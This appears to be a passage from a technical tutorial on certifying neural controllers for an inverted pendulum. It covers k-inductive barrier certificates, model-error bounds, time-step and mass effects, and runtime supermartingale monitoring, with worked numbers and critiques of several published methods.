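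A barrier function can also rise temporarily, provided that there is enough room between the certified set and the unsafe region. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a function B, a number of steps k and an allowance ε that satisfy four conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial region.
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε on the unsafe region.
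- B(x₁) ≤ B(x) + ε wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε.
- B(x_k) ≤ B(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

A run starts with B at zero or below. Over the next k − 1 steps, B can rise by at most ε per step, so it stays at or below (k − 1)ε and the run stays safe. On step k, B is again at zero or below, and the same reasoning applies to the next k steps. When k = 1, the conditions are the ordinary barrier conditions.

The untilted ellipse from the last example now gives a safety proof. On the linearised pendulum with u = −20θ − 6ω, take

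B(θ, ω) = 10.19θ² + ω² − 2.2, with k = 5 and ε = 0.08

At angles of 0.5 rad or more, B is at least 0.3475, above the required 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. The function V = B + 2.2 rises by at most 3 percent in a step. Wherever B ≤ 0.32, V is at most 2.52, so it rises by at most 0.076, which is within the allowed 0.08. V is always lower after five steps, and so is B. The proof covers every starting state with B ≤ 0, including a rod at rest at up to 0.46 rad. No level of the same function would satisfy the one-step conditions, because every level ellipse contains states that leave it on the next step.

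Wooding and colleagues found something similar with a trained certificate. Their main example is an artificial two-state system whose equations contain exponentials and squared sines and cosines. The certificate network has four hidden units, and they set k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The first candidate failed because B was above zero on part of the initial region and too low on part of the unsafe region. After they added 20 training points near the counterexample and retrained the network, the solver dReal found no violation. When they tested the same function against the one-step conditions, dReal found a counterexample.

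They conclude that only the relaxed conditions gave them a valid certificate. This is true of the function they tested, but a one-step certificate could still exist, because if the two-step proof is correct, the system is safe and the set of states its runs visit is a safe positive invariant. The benefit of the relaxed conditions, as with generalised Lyapunov functions, is that a simpler function can satisfy them. They also report that the relaxed search generally needed fewer rounds of retraining than the ordinary one, but give no counts for the comparison. On another system, with k = 3, the relaxed search still needed seven rounds.

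The system's equations are also partly unknown in these tests. The program receives a list of terms that may appear in them and works out the coefficients from a single trajectory, which has seven steps in the main example. This recovers the true system only if the list contains every term that matters and the measurements have no noise.

Checking more steps gives the solver a larger problem, because each step needs its own copy of the sine and the policy. A five-step check has 144 binary variables, compared with the 48 counted earlier for the one-step check.

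## Carrying the proof over to the true pendulum

The policy u = −9.7θ − 6ω balances the eight-piece model of the worked pendulum but not the pendulum itself. Near upright, the model replaces sin θ with 0.974θ, so gravity accelerates the rod by 9.56θ instead of 9.81θ. The policy's opposing acceleration of 9.7θ is enough to overcome gravity in the model but not in the true pendulum. A solver could therefore prove that the rod converges to upright in the model, even though the true pendulum does not.

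### A verdict that reverses

If gravity's slope at upright is a, one step near upright is

θ⁺ = θ + 0.05ω

ω⁺ = 0.05 (a − 9.7) θ + 0.7ω

and the larger eigenvalue is

λ = 0.85 + ½√(0.09 + 0.01(a − 9.7))

This is above 1 exactly when a is above 9.7.

| Model of the sine | Gravity slope at upright | Larger eigenvalue | Upright under this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pieces | 6.25 | 0.9677 | Stable |
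| 4 pieces | 8.83 | 0.9926 | Stable |
| 8 pieces | 9.56 | 0.9988 | Stable |
| 16 pieces | 9.75 | 1.0004 | Unstable |
| True sine | 9.81 | 1.0009 | Unstable |

A small deviation halves about every 30 seconds in the eight-piece model but doubles about every 38 seconds in the true pendulum. The true rod keeps tipping until it comes to rest at 0.26 rad, where 9.81 sin θ = 9.7θ. A rod that starts with a small deviation would therefore not reach a wall at 0.5 rad. If the wall were at 0.25 rad, a rod released at rest from 0.01 rad would hit it after about four minutes, but in the model, the same rod would return to upright.

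With a velocity weight of 6, the eight-piece model gives the wrong result for every policy with an angle weight between 9.56 and 9.81. Sixteen pieces narrow this range to between 9.75 and 9.81. More pieces narrow it further but never eliminate it, because a line from the origin to a later point on the sine curve is always flatter than the curve at the origin. The range is wider for the two-piece pendulum of Lechner and colleagues, where policies that push back with between 9.4 and 14.7 rad/s² per radian can pass on the model and fail on the true pendulum.

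The solver cannot detect this mistake, because the sine is not part of its problem. A quick precaution is to compute the eigenvalues at upright with the true slope, g/l. This shows whether the pendulum is stable at upright, but it doesn't check the rest of the certified set.

### Treating the error as a disturbance

The general repair uses the bound on the model's error from an earlier section. For angles within ±π/2, the eight-piece model gets the next velocity wrong by at most e = 0.0095 rad/s, and its formula for the next angle is exact. The true next velocity is therefore the model's next velocity plus some unknown d between −e and e. The closure condition becomes:

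for every x in S and every d from −e to e, the state (θ⁺, ω⁺ + d) is in S

where θ⁺ and ω⁺ come from the model. One of these values of d gives the true next state, so if none of them leads out of S, the true pendulum stays in S. The solver needs only one more variable, d, which is not restricted to whole numbers.

Take the ellipse V ≤ 6.4, which an earlier section built for the policy u = −20θ − 6ω, with

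V(θ, ω) = 26.67θ² + 3.14θω + 2.31ω²

On the eight-piece model, V falls by at least 0.96(θ² + ω²) per step, so V is at most 6.17 after a step from anywhere in the ellipse. The square root of V behaves like a distance from upright, and changing the velocity by d changes it by at most √2.31 |d|, which is 0.0144 for the largest error. The error therefore raises √V from at most 2.484 to at most 2.499, which keeps V below 6.25. No step of the true pendulum leaves the ellipse, so the ellipse is a safe positive invariant set, and the solver never evaluates a sine in proving this.

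The same calculation works for any e up to 0.030 rad/s. The largest error of a four-piece model is 0.035 rad/s, so the proof would fail with that bound, but this error occurs at angles beyond 0.785 rad, which are outside the ellipse. Inside the ellipse the error is at most 0.015 rad/s, so the proof succeeds. Computing a separate bound for each piece is therefore worthwhile.

The proof that the rod converges to upright does not carry over to the true pendulum. If d were 0.0095 rad/s on every step, it would act like a steady push of 0.19 rad/s², and the rod in the model would come to rest at 0.018 rad, about one degree from upright. The conditions must hold for this push too, so no Lyapunov function can prove convergence to upright. The remaining proof shows only that V falls wherever it is above 0.64, so the rod ends up within 0.16 rad of upright. Using a separate error bound for each piece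 reduces the 0.16 rad to 0.03 rad.

A tighter error bound near upright restores the full result. On the two pieces next to upright, sin θ lies between 0.974θ and θ, so the velocity error is at most 0.0125 |θ|, which is zero at upright. With this bound on those pieces and a constant bound further out, V decreases at every state except upright, which proves convergence. The policy u = −9.7θ − 6ω correctly fails the same check, because the permitted gravity slopes run from 9.56 to 9.81 and it cannot overcome those above 9.7.

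Lechner and colleagues proved safety only for their piecewise-linear pendulum. With the time step restored to their equation, their piecewise-linear approximation of the sine causes a velocity error of up to 0.155 rad/s per step within their safe region. Full torque changes the velocity by 0.469 rad/s per step, so a safety proof for the sine version would have to allow for an unknown disturbance up to about a third as strong as the motor. Their published invariant may or may not hold under that disturbance.

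### How published methods close the gap

Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, bound the error before they analyse the model. They train a small network N to imitate the original rate of change f, estimate the largest error ε from samples, and then ask a solver for any state in the domain where the error exceeds ε. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and continue. Once it finds none, every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of

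x' = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε

as long as it stays in the domain. If this larger family of trajectories avoids the unsafe region, so does the original system.

The experiments compared three kinds of network on systems other than the pendulum. The table gives averages for one system with two states. Its last column is the time needed to compute which states the model can reach within one second.

| Network output | Pieces | Error bound | Time to compute reachable states |
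|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on each piece | 73 | 1.97 | 16 s |
| Linear on each piece | 24 | 0.12 | 4.4 s |
| Smooth | 1 | 0.08 | 266 s |

The constant pieces are simple, but their large error makes the reachable sets grow, which cancels out much of the advantage. The smooth network is slightly more accurate than the piecewise-linear one but takes 60 times as long to analyse. Certifying the error can also take most of the time. For a system with six states, it took 323 seconds on average, while computing the reachable states took 0.26 seconds.

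Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, instead find a certificate on the model first and then check it on the original system. Their 2025 pendulum paper, described earlier, stopped at the model. The new paper uses the same scaled pendulum and policy, with a torque limit of 1.5, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a ReLU network to imitate the pendulum under this policy, as in the 2025 paper.
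2. Find a piecewise-linear barrier function h for the network by linear programming. The motion and h are both linear on each piece, so the program has to impose the conditions only at the corners of the pieces.
3. Repeat this with three settings of a parameter that limits how fast h may fall inside the set, and take the union of the three resulting sets. A union of invariant sets is itself invariant, because a trajectory that starts in one of them stays in that one.
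4. Check the boundary of the union against the original sine equation.
5. If the check fails at some state, measure the network's error there, add a disturbance of that size to the piece containing the state, and search again.

The boundary consists of straight edges. On an edge where h has slope p in the angle and q in the velocity, the condition in step 4 is

pω + q sin θ + 1.5 |q| ≥ 0

The last term is the most the motor can do to raise h. Samanipour and Poonawala report that the pendulum's result passed the check on the sine equation. Computing the sets took 34 seconds and the check took 12 seconds. For a cart-pole, the two stages took 1,349 and 117 seconds.

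Step 5 measures the error at a single state, so it does not bound the error over the whole piece. The result still holds because the guarantee comes from the final check of the original equation. A poor model adds rounds of searching but cannot cause a false proof.

Like the earlier check of control barrier functions, the final check shows only that some permitted torque keeps the rod in the set, so the policy still needs a safety filter. To certify the policy alone, the check would have to replace 1.5 |q| with q times the policy's torque.

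The other limitation is that Samanipour and Poonawala describe the check as exact but recommend general-purpose optimisers, such as those in SciPy, which can stop at a local minimum and miss a violation elsewhere on the edge. This is easy to avoid for a pendulum, because the condition along a straight edge depends only on the angle. Its smallest value is at one of the ends or where cos θ = (p/q)², so evaluating it at those points gives an exact answer, although this shortcut isn't available for a cart-pole.

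Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, also learn a model and prove their theorem for that model. Their pendulum has the same mass and length as the worked example, with time steps of 0.01 s. They fit a ReLU network with 64 hidden units to 2,000 random combinations of angle, velocity and torque, about as many points as a grid with 13 values per axis. They then train a policy with five hidden units and a barrier function with 20, and certify an invariant set for the learned model in under ten seconds. Extending this result to the sine pendulum would require a bound on the model's error over the whole set, which a low average error at the samples does not provide.

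Short steps make a low average error look better than it is. In 0.01 s, gravity changes the velocity of a rod at π/6 rad by only 0.049 rad/s, so a network that ignored gravity would be wrong by at most that much per step anywhere in the safe region.

Vaisi and colleagues estimate that two states can be at most 0.8 times as far apart after a step as they were before. On the true pendulum, two rods at ±π/6 rad with the same velocity stay equally far apart in angle after one step under any policy. So either the estimate is too low or the network's next angle is wrong by at least 0.1 rad for one of the rods, which seems reason enough to check the gap between the network and the true pendulum. They use the estimate to rule out jumps from the certified set to a separate region where the barrier function is also negative. That check has a wide margin, so a low estimate may do no harm there.

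### Time steps, mass and friction

Even a proof for the true sine is usually about a pendulum that moves in Euler steps. A real pendulum moves continuously while the motor holds its torque between updates, and this difference can also reverse a verdict. One example is the weakly damped policy u = −12θ − 0.2ω on the linearised worked pendulum.

| How the pendulum moves | Change in the size of a swing per 0.05 s |
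|---|---|
| Euler steps | Shrinks by 0.23 percent |
| Continuous motion, torque held for 0.05 s | Grows by 0.25 percent |
| Continuous motion, torque updated continuously | Shrinks by 0.5 percent |

Holding the torque over each step makes the motor respond to the angle half a step late on average. This delay adds energy to the swing and has the same effect as lowering the velocity weight by 12 × 0.025 = 0.3, which more than cancels the weight of 0.2. Euler's method delays the motor by a full step, but it also delays gravity. Because the two forces oppose each other, the effects of their delays mostly cancel, and the velocity weight falls by only 0.05 × (12 − 9.81) = 0.11. A proof would therefore show that upright is stable in the Euler model, but the real rod's swings would grow from 0.01 to 0.5 rad in about 80 seconds.

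The policy u = −20θ − 6ω has much more damping and passes. With the torque held, one exact step of the linearised pendulum is

θ⁺ = 0.987θ + 0.0427ω

ω⁺ = −0.512θ + 0.711ω

and V still falls by at least 0.93(θ² + ω²). The sine changes this only slightly, so the ellipse is an invariant for the real motion as well, as long as we look only at the moments when the motor updates.

Between updates, the rod could briefly lean further than at either end of the step. The angle exceeds its larger end value by at most 0.05²/8 times the largest acceleration, a bound of the same form as the one for the sine's straight-line pieces. In the ellipse, the motor and gravity together cannot accelerate the rod at more than about 17.5 rad/s², so the excess is less than 0.006 rad. Keeping the sampled angles within 0.494 rad, as the slightly smaller ellipse V ≤ 6.24 does, therefore guarantees a limit of 0.5 rad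 at every moment.

The model may also have the wrong mass. If the ball weighs 1.1 kg instead of 1 kg, gravity accelerates it just as fast, but the motor's effect is 9 percent weaker. At the largest torque in the ellipse, this changes the velocity by 0.058 rad/s per step, nearly twice the constant error of 0.030 rad/s that the ellipse can tolerate. But the error is proportional to the torque, and a check that uses this fact shows that V falls on every step for any mass from 1 to 1.4 kg. Only the two extreme masses need checking, because V(x⁺) is a quadratic in 1/m that curves upwards, so it is largest at one end of the range.

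Friction that the model leaves out usually helps, because it slows the rod. Overestimating friction is more dangerous, since the proof then relies on braking that the real machine doesn't have. Dry friction, which resists even a rod at rest, can also keep the rod from settling exactly upright. If the bearing can resist 0.2 N·m, the rod under u = −20θ − 6ω can stick up to 0.02 rad from upright, although the ellipse is still safe.

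### Monitoring the certificate in operation

These repairs require knowing in advance how large each error can be. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a monitor that checks the certificate against the real motion while the system runs and raises an alarm when the two no longer agree.

On a pendulum without noise, V has to fall on every step, so a single rise shows that the model is wrong. When there is noise, V is a supermartingale and may rise on individual steps even if the model is right, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps.

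The monitor does this by betting imaginary money. It starts with a capital of 1 and gives each step a score, which is positive if the certificate rose more than its condition allows on average. The score is scaled so that it is never below −1. Before each step, the monitor stakes a fraction λ of its capital, and afterwards multiplies the capital by 1 + λ × score. With a stake of one half, for example, a score of 0.2 increases the capital by 10 percent and a score of −0.2 reduces it by 10 percent. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20.

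If the certificate's condition holds, the average score is zero or negative, so no way of choosing stakes can increase the capital on average. The capital is therefore a supermartingale, and the α/β bound from an earlier section applies with α = 1 and β = 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long the monitor runs.

The stakes affect only how soon the monitor detects a real problem. Giacobbe and colleagues choose them from past scores by weighting all retained scores equally, favouring recent ones, or favouring those from states near the current one. The last option helps when the certificate fails only in one part of the state space, because the monitor can bet more when the system returns there.

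Small violations take a long time to detect. Suppose the average score is 0.1, no score exceeds 1, and the monitor puts its whole capital on a suitable fixed stake. Their bound then guarantees an alarm with 95 percent probability within about 4,800 steps. Halving the average score quadruples that number. In a test on a simple linear system, they weakened the controller by 5 percent, and no version of the monitor raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20 percent, every version raised an alarm in every run.

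For the pendulum, they took two trained policies with their certificates from earlier work and added gusts, random torques that push the rod away from upright. To get longer runs, they slowed the motion to a twentieth of its original speed. The table shows how many observations passed before half of the 50 runs had raised an alarm. A dash means fewer than half ever did. The network for the "logarithmic" certificate outputs the logarithm of the certificate's value. In the last two columns, the ordinary certificate must fall on average by 0.0005 per step, and the logarithmic one by 0.05 percent per step.

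| Certificate | Gust strength | Must not rise, equal weights | Must not rise, nearby states | Must fall, equal weights | Must fall, nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.075 | – | – | – | 4,057 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | – | – | 6,237 | 4,662 |
| Ordinary | 0.125 | – | – | 7,079 | 5,535 |
| Logarithmic | 0.075 | 13,353 | 4,807 | 9,897 | 4,119 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1 | 12,367 | 4,400 | 9,063 | 3,688 |
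| Logarithmic | 0.125 | 11,656 | 3,691 | 8,514 | 3,210 |

Favouring nearby states gave earlier alarms whenever both methods reached the halfway mark. Stronger gusts triggered alarms earlier with the logarithmic certificate but later with the ordinary certificate, so the delay does not reliably measure a disturbance's strength.

These results show that the monitor responds to gusts, but not that the gusts broke a valid certificate. Giacobbe and colleagues did not re-verify the certificates after changing the speed of the motion, so the conditions may already have failed without gusts. Fewer than half of the gust-free runs raised an alarm, but those alarms may have been correct, so we cannot treat this fraction as a false-alarm rate.

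An alarm also comes too late to catch a falling rod. At a twentieth of the speed, 4,000 observations cover about as much motion as 200 ordinary steps. That is ten seconds on the worked pendulum, far longer than a fall takes. The monitor is better suited to slow changes, such as a motor that gradually weakens. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response to an alarm, such as a backup controller, to future work.
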